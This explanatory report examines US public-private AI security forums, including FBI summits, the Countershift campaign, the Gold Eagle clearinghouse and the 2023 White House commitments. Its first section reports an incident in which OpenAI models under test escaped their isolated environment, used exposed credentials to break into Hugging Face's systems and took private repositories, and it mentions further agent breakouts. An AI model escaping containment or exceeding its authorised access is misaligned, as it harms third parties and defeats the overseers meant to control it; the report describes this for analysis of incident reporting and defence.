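# Government and industry collaboration on AI security: summits, information sharing and their effect on firms

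## What are public-private AI security forums for?

A public-private AI security forum is a meeting or standing body in which government agencies and companies, often with researchers, discuss threats that involve artificial intelligence. These forums range from single-evening events to bodies that have kept membership lists for decades. Most in the United States are voluntary, so firms have no legal duty to attend or to do anything afterwards.

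These forums exist because the government does not own most of what it wants to protect. Private companies build the frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and run most of the power stations, banks and water systems that attackers might target. *CIA, Industry Officials Warn Advanced AI Models Reshaping Federal Cybersecurity* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Dan Richard, a CIA official, put the private share of US critical infrastructure at 80 percent. Officials can order federal agencies to fix their own computers, but elsewhere they often have to ask for cooperation. In Executive Order 14409, President Trump called for binding directives to protect civilian government systems and for "voluntary collaboration" with the AI industry and infrastructure operators (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

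### The main US bodies

Six names come up again and again.

- The FBI leads what officials call threat response, which the Congressional Research Service describes as investigating cyber activity, attributing it to particular people or groups, and helping to share intelligence about it.
- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sits in the Department of Homeland Security and helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend their systems.
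- The NSA, or National Security Agency, is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, and under Trump's order its director decides which AI models have cyber capabilities strong enough to need special handling.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers and is meant to be industry's main point of contact in government.
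- The Treasury looks after the financial system and, under the same order, leads the creation of a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI.
- ISACs, or information sharing and analysis centers, are member bodies that circulate threat information within a single sector, such as banking or electricity.

In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still write AI, so government documents from late 2026 use both terms for the same thing. CAISI was renamed as a result of the order. The page for it on the website of NIST, its parent agency, is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although the assessment titles listed there still use "CAISI".

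### What the forums discuss

"AI security" covers at least three problems that have little in common except the technology.

The threat most often in the news is attackers who use AI as a tool. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had been running largely automated campaigns since at least October against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) described tools that handle every step from the first scan of a target to the theft of its data. Speed is the main change. Attackers using one such tool sometimes went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, the FBI's Brett Leatherman said in a video quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*. AI can also help attackers prepare. In August,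 *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reported a joint warning about AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring software, for attacking the Siemens controllers that run pumps in the energy, water and farming industries.

AI systems are targets too. Bryan Vorndran, then head of the FBI's Cyber Division, gave a rough classification of these attacks, borrowed from NIST, at a Washington AI Network (2024) event at FBI headquarters. An evasion attack, which most people call a jailbreak, gets around a model's controls. A poisoning attack corrupts the data that the model depends on. A privacy attack, as Vorndran explained it, steals the algorithm or the data behind the model. Privacy attacks overlap with industrial espionage, where Vorndran was most worried about China. He said its hacking program was bigger than those of all other nations combined.

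AI capabilities can also be stolen without a break-in. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. At a June 2026 hearing transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), the subcommittee's Republican chair, Andy Ogles, warned of capabilities distilled from American laboratories and released to the world without their safeguards.

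The remaining problem is that an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, may do something nobody authorised, even with no attacker in the usual sense. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models, with their safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out, found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and combined them with flaws in its systems to break in. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's report, cited in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

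Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disputed headlines that called the agent rogue. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had a task and cheated to complete it. On that reading, the developer failed at its job of containing the agent. A company and the FBI are natural allies against a foreign hacker, but when the agent is the company's own, the company comes to a forum having to explain its own conduct as well as provide information about the incident.

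### Who knows what, and who keeps quiet

The same break-in shows how the facts about one incident can be split between companies. Hugging Face had the traces on its own network and had announced the previous week that an autonomous agent had driven the attack from end to end, but it could only guess at the source. According to *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* (Gokmen, 2026), Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue said the company suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. OpenAI could tie the activity to its own models, but it detected nothing suspicious until 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. A standing channel between the two companies might not have shortened that delay by much, since OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report. But with a contact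 at each lab, Hugging Face could at least have asked whether the agent was theirs.

Agencies have a view across many victims, which neither company had. The FBI's December warning came with 102 network addresses linked to the attacks. Each is an indicator of compromise, a technical trace that reveals an intrusion, and a single victim would probably have seen only a few of them. Jonathan Lenzner, then the FBI's chief of staff, made the general point to the Washington AI Network that the bureau gets some data points, a company gets others, and neither has the whole picture.

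Outside researchers contribute by checking other participants' claims. AI developers disclosed a series of further agent breakouts after the Hugging Face affair, often weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A forum made up only of agencies and developers would have had to rely on the developers' own disclosures.

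Firms have plenty of information to share, but not all of them share it. The oldest reason is concern for their reputation. In Federal News Network's *FBI building relationships with private sector to improve cybersecurity responses*, an FBI official explained that companies hesitate to call the bureau after an attack because they fear further exposure and lost business, especially if they hold government contracts. Firms also face legal risk. Pape (2026) reported in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* that, when the Treasury's clearinghouse opened, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank reporting flaws to it might attract regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Sharing Act) removes some of that legal risk, but it cannot remove the commercial problem that a warning helps rivals while the firm that gives it bears the cost.

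Agencies also withhold information. In December 2026 officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China of breaking into systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, according to a New York Times report cited in Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. No US agency had publicly confirmed the suspicion, and China rejected it. A company trying to judge whether it might be targeted next would have wanted more information.

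### Four kinds of forum

A one-off summit brings senior people together for a day or two and ends, at most, with a statement. The best-known example is the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits can draw attention to a problem, but they are a poor way to share information that quickly goes out of date. For example, the FBI told organisations to check the 102 addresses on its list against current data before blocking them, because cloud providers keep reassigning addresses to new customers, so a list like that would be out of date by the next annual meeting.

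Standing membership bodies meet repeatedly, and their members come to know one another. Examples include the ISACs and InfraGard, which the FBI's *InfraGard* page describes as an association of people from businesses, universities, local police and elsewhere who share information to prevent hostile acts against the United States. Leading AI developers founded a similar body, the nonprofit Frontier Model Forum, to work on safety and security.

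In an operational exchange, the parties do the work together. The main new one is Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July 2026 to collect reports of software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that reporting is not mandatory. CAISI's testing of models before release is also an operational exchange.

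A negotiated pledge is a text that firms sign. For example, six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on 29 September 2026. They agreed to let outside auditors assess the safety of their systems and to meet regularly to set best practice, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

Not every event fits a single category. The accord came out of a White House gathering and includes a promise of more, so it also has features of a summit and a standing body. On 30 November 2026, the FBI launched Countershift, a 90-day campaign run through all 55 of its field offices. It fits none of the four categories neatly because it consists mostly of advice from the bureau.

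### How a meeting could change a firm

Most organisers of these events assume that the events change what companies do. This might happen in five ways, some much more plausible than others.

The most direct way a forum can help firms is by giving them new information. If a security team learns that ARTEX attackers sometimes leave the word "artex" in file names, or open several accounts within seconds, it can write a detection rule the next morning, which it couldn't do from general talk about rising threats. But the FBI has already published those signs, so a forum adds something only if it shares what the FBI won't publish or explains what a firm would otherwise misread.

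Personal contacts matter most after something has gone wrong. Vorndran asked the audience at FBI headquarters to imagine a start-up that discovers Russian operatives using its AI to write fraudulent emails. Vorndran said the bureau had seen founders who already knew whom to call and founders who did not, and that with strangers it starts "from square one".

Public promises work by exposing firms to embarrassment if they break them. Customers, journalists and investors can hold a firm to a text it has signed, provided the text is specific enough to break. The accord's clause on outside auditors is more or less specific enough. Lebanon24's *هجمات الذكاء الاصطناعي تتصاعد...أكثر من 100 شركة تتحرك* describes an open letter from August 2026 in which more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for the public and private sectors to cooperate against AI-enabled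 attacks. That call is too general, since it is hard to see how a signatory could be caught breaking it.

A less visible purpose of these forums is to let firms compare their security with that of their peers. A security chief who hears that three competitors isolate their test systems more strictly can use this to argue for changes to the board. The regular meetings promised in the accord could have this effect, but members could also settle on whatever the least careful of them already does.

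The prospect of regulation can also put pressure on firms to join a voluntary scheme. Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* advised banks to expect that their regulators may eventually take an interest in whether they participate. The federal threat is weaker for AI developers, because Trump's order expressly creates no licensing requirement for new models. Pressure can also make firms less willing to share information. In October 2026 the White House AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report security incidents or face unspecified consequences. By November its officials were urging agencies to limit liability for such incidents for 12 months, because enforcement might discourage firms from sharing what they know, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*,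 which relayed a Bloomberg report.

### Four levels of evidence

People often use the wrong kind of evidence to judge whether these forums work. It helps to distinguish four levels of evidence.

Attendance is the easiest thing to establish about these forums. The host of a 2024 evening event at FBI headquarters remarked that people from OpenAI were in the room. The remark is evidence that they heard the talk, but not of what OpenAI did afterward.

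A published policy is a statement of what a firm does or intends to do. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would introduce stricter network restrictions, more isolated test environments, stronger access controls and better monitoring. The statement doesn't show that OpenAI made these changes, but it is useful because outsiders can later ask whether it did.

Changed practice means that people in the firm now do something different. ExecutiveGov reported that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Handing over an unreleased model is a change in practice, and a bigger commitment than signing an agreement to do so. However, an evaluation does not always imply a cooperative developer, because CAISI also assesses models that anyone can download,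 such as the Chinese GLM-5.2. Access also does not show that the developer fixed what the testers found.

A changed outcome means less harm, through fewer successful intrusions, smaller losses or faster recovery. This is the forums' ultimate purpose and by far the hardest level to reach. Vorndran claimed to have reached it, saying that organisations that build a relationship with the FBI early "all fare better" when trouble comes. Lenzner added that the success stories in the bureau's morning briefings more often than not involve firms it already knew.

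They may well be right. But a company that gets to know its local FBI field office before an incident probably also has a capable security team, a tested recovery plan and managers who take security seriously, so it would fare better than others even without that contact. This is a selection effect, meaning a difference between participants and others that existed before they joined. Separating it from the effect of the relationship itself would require comparing firms that were equally well prepared at the start, and impressions from a morning briefing don't provide that comparison.

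## How do the FBI and research institutions bring firms together?

The FBI meets companies at events ranging from conferences with hundreds of guests to private talks between an agent and a firm's lawyer. The bureau usually chooses the audience and the subject. Research institutions provide some of the venues and also run their own technical meetings. The biggest difference among these events is that some produced guidance firms can still use, while others produced only speeches.

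### Two summits in 2023

In 2023 the FBI held a Cyber Threat Summit in Atlanta, at the conference centre of the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the applied research arm of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that China had stolen huge amounts of data, that this data was ideal for training AI models, and that China could then use the models for more hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Top FBI officials warn of ‘unparalleled’ threat from China and AI*.

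Bryan Vorndran said that the most sophisticated attacks on AI models and the data behind them, such as data poisoning, were "still mostly found in research literature and not yet in the wild". A security chief could conclude from this that data theft, which was already happening, should take priority over poisoned training data, which was mostly a future problem. The rest of CyberScoop's account of the day consists of warnings and a general promise to work with private partners.

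Firms that didn't attend probably didn't miss much. A few days later, an FBI official publicly warned that foreign actors were targeting American AI companies' algorithms, computing infrastructure and staff, according to The Record. The government seems to have given more specific advice in private. Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity official, told CyberScoop that it had given leading AI firms defensive briefings about their models.

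The FBI and the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford University, held a grander summit in Palo Alto that October. More than 450 people came, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Unprecedented response to unprecedented threat’* (2023). The draw was the heads of the domestic security services of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, who had never appeared together in public before. New Zealand's service, the NZSIS, said the summit was meant to update private-sector executives on states that wanted to steal their ideas (NZSIS's *Five Eyes summit promotes secure innovation* (2023)). At the public panel, the executives listened while Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state who directs Hoover, questioned the five intelligence chiefs. The Hoover Institution noted that the officials also met separately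 with people from industry and universities during the visit.

In Palo Alto, unlike in Atlanta, the five agencies issued a written set of five shared security principles for technology companies, but they did not read them to the audience. In the Hoover Institution's transcript (2023), Rice asks whether the chiefs will keep everyone in the dark about the principles. Ken McCallum, then the head of Britain's MI5, refers the audience to the website because reciting them is probably not the best use of the time.

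The advice was not especially new either. The NZSIS said the principles broadly matched what New Zealand's agencies already told businesses. The change was that five governments now endorsed the same short text, which helps a start-up with offices in London and California that would otherwise have to reconcile two sets of advice.

### Secure Innovation and who used it

The principles came with a longer guide called Secure Innovation. Two British bodies wrote it: the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. They aimed it at start-ups developing new technology and included a free quick-start guide for founders with no security training, according to MI5's *Five Eyes launch drive to secure innovation* (2023). McCallum said on stage that the agencies wrote such guidance with people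 in the industries concerned. He thought making an average start-up as hard a target as MI5 would be a false victory.

The advice is practical and fairly general. In *Secure Innovation*, the American version, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence tells founders to identify their company's most important assets, put barriers around them and limit who can access them. It suggests asking whether a prospective partner has links to a foreign military or operates under laws that could force it to hand over data. It also advises founders to consider what they would lose if an investor looked through their proprietary information and then backed out.

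Some data on use is available for Britain. In October 2024, when the other four countries adopted the full guide, the NCSC said that more than 500 British technology companies had already made a "bespoke action plan" (NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups* (2024)). To get a plan, a company answers what the NPSA calls a few simple questions in an online tool, which points out gaps in its security.

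At least 500 companies looked at their own security and got a list of things to fix, but the figure doesn't show how many fixed them. It is also hard to judge whether 500 is a lot without knowing how many start-ups the agencies hoped to reach.

A later British scheme comes closer to measuring whether firms change their practices. In July 2025 the UK government offered security reviews to up to 500 small and medium-sized firms. An approved reviewer visits the firm, writes a report with recommendations, and returns after six months to see what has improved. The firm pays £500 and the government pays £2,500, according to *Funding for Secure Innovation Security Reviews* (2025), so filling every place would cost the government £1.25 million. Each firm can also get a £300 voucher towards Cyber Essentials, a British certificate of basic security.

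The six-month visit is the valuable part because it compares a company with its earlier state. It can't separate the effect of the review from improvements the company would have made anyway, and a selection effect is likely because firms have to apply and pay £500. The places were due to run out by March 2026, but Innovate UK's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews* (2026) gives the scheme's closing date as 31 January 2027. NPSA's *Secure Innovation* page gives the number of reviews on offer but not the number firms have taken up.

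The American effort looks weaker. The page where ODNI published its version is now archived, with a notice that it is no longer maintained and that some links may not work. Founders can still read the advice, but it won't be updated to cover new threats.

### Universities and local contacts

The FBI's Academia Summit of October 2019 had a narrower audience of university leaders and research security staff, and covered research theft in general rather than AI in particular. It left a fuller record than Atlanta did. The FBI's six-page summary (FBI, 2019) lists who spoke, what university staff asked and what three working groups suggested. One group wanted a regular forum for universities to exchange information. Another made the sensible request that up-to-date information reach "the right people at the right time", but this didn't commit anyone to act.

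The summary's case study of Ohio State University describes what a local FBI contact does. An agent serves as the university's liaison, passes on news of threats, gathers information, talks to the compliance office and puts staff in touch with the right people at the bureau. When the Chinese consulate asked to visit the campus, Ohio State refused. The consulate's people came anyway, and the university then worked with the FBI and the State Department on how to respond.

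Stacy Rastauskas, an Ohio State vice president, suggested that this incident sped up the creation of a board to oversee research security. The university also revised its policies and began investigating researchers who failed to disclose financial information. These changes in practice were more concrete than anything that came out of the two later summits. Ohio State, which had been working with the FBI for about ten years, made them in response to an unwelcome visit, not because of the summit.

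When Carl Taylor arrived at the University of Kansas, it had little interaction with the FBI. He built a security programme by drawing on his 25 years of experience with the bureau, but few start-ups could hire someone with that background.

Most organisations have no FBI agent assigned to them and usually reach the bureau through the nearest field office or InfraGard, a membership association. Michael Sullivan of the FBI's private-sector office said at the summit that the field office is the main channel for local contact. A university representative there praised InfraGard and the FBI's Citizens Academy as ways of getting to know the bureau. Wray agreed that this takes time and said that a comfortable setting helps. He also said that FBI office space at universities would have been unthinkable a decade earlier. By 2023 the bureau had space at several, though not at Stanford (The Stanford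 Daily).

The FBI runs the CISO (chief information security officer) Academy, a week-long course for senior security staff at companies. Ronald Bushar, CISO of Google Public Sector, attended the first one and called it "an amazing program", according to AFCEA's *Federal Agency and Industry Partnerships Help Expand Cyber Skill Sets*. A week together probably builds more trust than an afternoon of speeches. But Bushar's praise is evidence only that he enjoyed the course, and his employer sells to the government.

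### Lawyers as the audience

In 2026 the FBI's Cyber Division held a roundtable for outside counsel, the law firms that companies hire after a breach. These lawyers often decide whether a company contacts the FBI at all. The National Law Review published a lawyers' account of the meeting, *FBI Cyber Officials Suggest Best Practices and Potential Benefits of Promptly Reporting* (2026).

The officials mostly pitched the benefits of working with the FBI. They said that a team at the bureau had frozen nearly $680 million on behalf of fraud victims in 2025, and they cited outside figures on how much victims save by involving law enforcement. They also said that the FBI, in its first attempt to count AI-related crime, had recorded more than 22,000 complaints in 2025, with losses of about $893 million. The lawyers' account calls this a likely "massive undercount", since it includes only crimes that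 people reported to the FBI as involving AI.

The officials then gave ten recommendations, such as keeping backups offline and cutting the number of administrator accounts. These were the same ten as in Operation Winter SHIELD, a campaign the FBI had launched earlier in the year, so the lawyers could already have read them. Biometric Update's *FBI launches operation Winter Shield to strengthen cyber defenses nationwide* describes the campaign.

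The more valuable news was that the FBI may sometimes accept information from a victim without learning the victim's name. A lawyer can immediately pass that offer on to a nervous client. Reaching lawyers is also efficient, because one law firm may advise dozens of companies. The published account has a drawback for the FBI, because companies that have never hired the firm can also read the offer and may hold the bureau to it.

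### What the FBI promised in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the FBI published a 17-page Cyber Strategy with four parts: disrupting attackers, supporting victims, working with partners and improving its own capabilities. Leatherman announced it at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he said he wanted industry to be "an operational partner in this fight" and not just swap threat intelligence with the bureau.

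According to MeriTalk, the FBI plans urgent, automated sharing of threat intelligence with infrastructure owners and "trusted private-sector partners", and it will keep warning organisations when attackers have broken into their systems or are about to attack. It also wants field offices in every region to set up contacts with companies before a crisis. The bureau argues that one firm's report can help it detect an attacker, warn others and take down the attacker's servers sooner. It has pledged to collect only the evidence it needs and to use the least intrusive method feasible.

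In an early 2026 episode of the FBI podcast *Ahead of the Threat*, Leatherman described how the exchange works after a breach. A company gives the FBI indicators of compromise, not its customers' data. The FBI checks them against its own files and those of its partners. If they match a known attacker, the bureau can tell the company who is in its network and help it look for the intruder elsewhere in its systems. Kristin Grimes, who leads the FBI's Cyber Law Unit, added that the bureau can combine a company's data with classified material and send the improved version back to companies.

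Firms have a good reason to share information with the FBI, because no private firm can search its classified files. It also matters which firms the FBI treats as trusted partners. A small company outside that group would probably get a warning only when the FBI learned that someone was attacking it, while larger firms received a steady feed of information.

Other commitments are easier to check. The bureau will name a coordinator in every field office for industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. It will also expand the CISO Academy, the Cyber Executive Summits and a leadership programme called LinCY, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Publishes First-Ever Cyber Strategy, With Focus on Disrupting Threat Actors*.

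The promises to share information are harder to assess. The strategy had no implementation plan when it came out, and Leatherman told reporters that there was no deadline for writing one. He said the Cyber Division would judge its success by the bureau's usual measures, such as arrests, money recovered and victims engaged (The Record's *FBI puts its cyber strategy on paper*). An office could do well on all of these while sharing very little, because none of them shows whether, for example, a power company received a useful warning in time.

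The FBI had made such a promise before. Wray announced a new cyber strategy in September 2020, when the FBI also stressed closer partnerships, although news coverage called the 2026 document the FBI's first public cyber strategy. In a document from 2020, the FBI committed itself to "sharing as much as possible as quickly as possible". The 2026 strategy's vision reuses its predecessor's phrase about confidence "in a digitally connected world".

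### How Countershift works

Countershift is an FBI campaign that aims to turn lessons from the bureau's investigations into steps firms can take now. It runs from 30 November 2026 to 1 March 2027. It is open to everyone from the largest corporations to family businesses, police departments and county governments, according to *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026). CISA and the NSA contribute expertise.

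The immediate cause of the FBI's Countershift campaign was the spread of automated tools such as ARTEX, which the FBI warned about on 13 November. On 1 December, CISA issued an emergency bulletin that named four more tools (Infosecurity Magazine). The FBI built the campaign around six changes that defenders face and paired each with an action. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* describes them as follows.

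| Focus area | What the FBI asks organisations to do |
|---|---|
| Defend at machine speed | Decide in advance who can act in an emergency, and cut off an attacker's access after an account takeover |
| Secure machine identities | Find out what the passwords and keys used by software can reach, and how to disable them if someone steals them |
| Secure the software you trust | Check updates before installing them, and be ready to remove a harmful one quickly |
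| Secure and harness super intelligence | Restrict the powers of AI tools, have a person sign off on important decisions, and put the tools to work in defence |
| Verify who gets access | Confirm identities, because attackers pose as job applicants, employees and suppliers |
| Operate through disruption | Plan to keep essential services going, and check that systems are safe before restoring them |

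The first item is mostly about management. If an attacker can gain privileged access in under three hours, a company that needs an executive's approval to disconnect a server at 3 a.m. may lose the server before the executive responds. Giving the night-shift engineer authority to disconnect servers takes little effort, but someone senior has to agree beforehand.

The second and fourth items closely fit the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's models got in partly by using exposed login credentials, which a company could have disabled faster if it had known what each one gave access to. The models were also AI tools that did more than anyone had allowed. The advice is therefore relevant to AI developers as well as to banks and water utilities, which might seem the more obvious audience.

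All six sets of guidance were ready on the first day, and the FBI plans to add more during the campaign. It also asks organisations to get to know their local field office and to report suspected intrusions promptly. Caputo said most businesses deal with the bureau only after an attack. If attackers can now hit many companies at once, the FBI has its own reason to want fewer victims, since each one adds to its caseload.

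It is doubtful that advice of this kind changes much. Biometric Update reports that Sherrod DeGrippo of Microsoft, a partner in Winter SHIELD, wrote that many organisations already know what they should do but struggle to do it. If so, a small utility with two IT staff needs time, money or another employee more than further advice. The FBI funded the earlier campaign from its existing budget. In *Will the executive branch’s new cyber strategy be a watershed moment*, the law firm Kennedys said it remained to be seen whether companies would respond differently to attacks.

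The field offices give Countershift one advantage over a list, because an agent who knows a company can ask in February whether it has tested its emergency plan. As of 5 December the campaign was less than a week old, so it was too early for results. The number of organisations that tested their plans would be a much better sign of success than the number that visited the website.

### What research hosts add

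When a research institution hosts a meeting, company engineers can more easily discuss weaknesses in their own products because the institution cannot open a criminal case. It can also invite people who know in detail how an attack works, and it often publishes its work.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government but are not part of it, held a two-day meeting on securing AI systems in April 2026. The National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds research, requested it. The speakers included people from Microsoft, Meta, Qualcomm and Security Superintelligence Labs. They discussed how to test the security of AI systems, which existing cybersecurity tools would also work for AI, and how to secure AI agents, according to *Securing AI Systems* (D’Amico, 2026).

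Companies did some of the speaking at this meeting, whereas in Palo Alto they were mainly the audience for the public panel. D'Amico wrote in May that the meeting would contribute to an issue paper on research priorities and gaps, to help researchers coordinate their work. The academies also planned a separate expert consultation on what AI means for cybersecurity. Other researchers can check and dispute an issue paper more easily than a speech about a growing threat, though the paper won't stop intrusions in the short term.

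Oak Ridge National Laboratory's AI summit went into more technical detail. The lab's Center for AI Security Research, which opened in September 2023, gave a day of talks to 40 researchers and guests. One talk covered ways to influence a language model without access to its algorithm, and another covered polyglot files, which contain two file types and so may get past a system that checks for only one (Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems*).

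This kind of detail matters if, as Vorndran said in Atlanta, the most sophisticated attacks on AI appear first in research papers. Researchers will then often know about an attack before the FBI has a case to investigate. A firm that waits for lessons from investigations, such as those Winter SHIELD and Countershift provide, learns about an attack after it has hurt somebody.

A research host doesn't guarantee openness. Oak Ridge belongs to the Department of Energy, so it is neutral only in that it doesn't police anyone. Its meeting was the most technical of these, but left one of the least detailed public records. The laboratory's public account is a short news item with the subjects of some talks and a group photograph. It names no companies and links to no proceedings, so outsiders can't find out what the 40 guests learned. Hoover published a transcript of its panel, although it consists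 of general warnings.

### Does information flow both ways?

Companies and universities have long complained that the FBI takes more information than it gives. At the 2019 summit, an attendee told Wray that people should not hide behind security clearances, and that the more facts and statistics universities got, the better. Wray replied that the bureau had more than 1,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal intellectual property and had to keep some things confidential. He added that the bureau could sometimes share a fact without revealing its source (FBI).

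By 2023 Wray was describing the exchange as a success. He said in Palo Alto that insights were flowing in both directions and that companies had begun to suggest ways the FBI could protect them better. Some of the more sophisticated companies also ran joint operations with the bureau, according to the Hoover Institution. The FBI's work with Microsoft to take down the infrastructure behind Lumma, a piece of malicious software (The Record), supports that last point, but Microsoft is not a typical company.

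In September 2026, Leatherman told reporters that the FBI used to withhold information to preserve the chance of an operation, and that changing this had taken "a culture shift" among agents who feared tipping off their targets. "Our posture is: share until it hurts," he said. He now asks his teams to imagine the victim in the room and justify withholding information from them (Cybersecurity Dive).

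His admission confirms that the complaint was fair in the past. It is harder to tell whether it is still fair, because the evidence of change comes from the FBI. In the ARTEX case, the bureau published its warning on 13 November, although the attacks had been going on since at least August. That is a long delay when a break-in takes three hours, but the FBI may have acted quickly if it discovered the early attacks only in the autumn. Outsiders cannot judge this without knowing when the bureau first had the information. If the FBI regularly published the time between discovery and warning, that would answer the complaint better than another promise.

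In public the FBI mostly gives general advice, such as the ten recommendations it repeated to the lawyers, but it wants victims to share specific evidence of what an intruder did in their network. A company can therefore attend every summit, read every guide and still feel that it gives more than it gets. The automated sharing planned in the strategy would do more to fix this than further events, provided that it reaches firms beyond those the bureau favours.

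### Confiding in an investigator

The other complaint is that a company can't speak freely to people whose job is to investigate crimes. The FBI knows this is hurting it. Leatherman said in September 2026 that companies had become less willing to share information over the past few years. He said he didn't know exactly why, but attributed it partly to doubts about what the FBI could offer and partly to fear of what it might tell regulators. He had often seen outside lawyers control what reached the bureau for weeks, which gave intruders time to entrench themselves (Cybersecurity Dive).

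Grimes said on the podcast that the FBI does not share victims' information with regulators "for regulatory purposes". It sends regulators back to the company and its lawyers and tells them to use their own powers (FBI). This should reassure a company that worries an agent will give its information to a regulator, but a regulator who hears about the breach elsewhere can still ask the company for the same facts.

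Leatherman also argues that staying silent about an attack is riskier than reporting it, and that no company can remove Chinese government hackers better alone than with the FBI's help. He is probably right about many companies, especially those without a large security team. But some of the benefit goes to others, since an early report lets the FBI pursue the attackers before they reach the next victim. A lawyer has a duty to one client, who carries the legal and commercial risk of reporting. Summits with law firms and private talks before an incident can correct a lawyer's mistaken fears, but they can't remove the conflict between the client's interests and those of other potential victims.

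AI developers face a further difficulty because nearly all of the FBI's assurances are for victims. Grimes said that the bureau treats the companies that come to it as victims and never wants to "revictimize" them. OpenAI was not the victim in the Hugging Face break-in. The FBI investigates all kinds of computer intrusions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, so a developer whose agent breaks into another company's network would be reporting its own system to the agency that could investigate it. The developer might have no criminal liability, but it would want a lawyer's opinion before reporting the break-in, and the other company's systems could stay exposed while it waited.

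## How do high-level summits produce commitments from AI companies?

When presidents and ministers meet chief executives, the companies usually sign a short text of promises. The FBI's events, by contrast, mostly give companies advice.

Officials and companies normally settle a draft beforehand, because a lunch or a two-day summit is too short to negotiate one. The event sets a deadline, since they don't want to tell a president that the text isn't ready. A short list of signers helps, because each extra company can ask for softer wording. The leaders then sign or announce the text in public, and officials follow up afterward, sometimes after a long delay.

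The White House commitments of July 2023 show the preparation most clearly. According to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the official fact sheet, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May. The companies asked for another meeting, on cybersecurity threats. The administration consulted 20 countries about the commitments, and on 21 July it brought seven companies to the White House to announce them.

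Chief executives' attendance matters because usually only a company's top leaders can promise to hire an auditor or hold back a product. A security manager at an FBI roundtable can bring advice back to the company but usually can't commit it to such steps.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises, and the full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

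The companies' main security promise was to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to develop it. They agreed to give access only to staff whose jobs required it, to run a programme to detect insider threats, and to keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The companies also agreed to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, for example through bug bounties.

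Two of the promises listed under safety also concern security. Before major releases, companies would have people attack their models, a practice known as red-teaming, and look for dangers such as hacking skills or an ability to self-replicate. They would also set up or join a forum for sharing information about new threats and attempts to get around safeguards.

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept some of these commitments, such as running a bounty programme. But companies promised only to "work toward" information sharing, and "appropriately secure" could describe almost any server room that has not been breached.

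The promises were also narrower than the headlines suggested, because those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available. The text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the existing models, so the promise about weights, read literally, didn't cover GPT-4, which was probably one of the models most worth stealing at the time.

*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, identifies two other gaps. The companies promised to release weights only when they intended to, but didn't say how they would decide. They also didn't explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious problem, publish a report about it and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its commitments.

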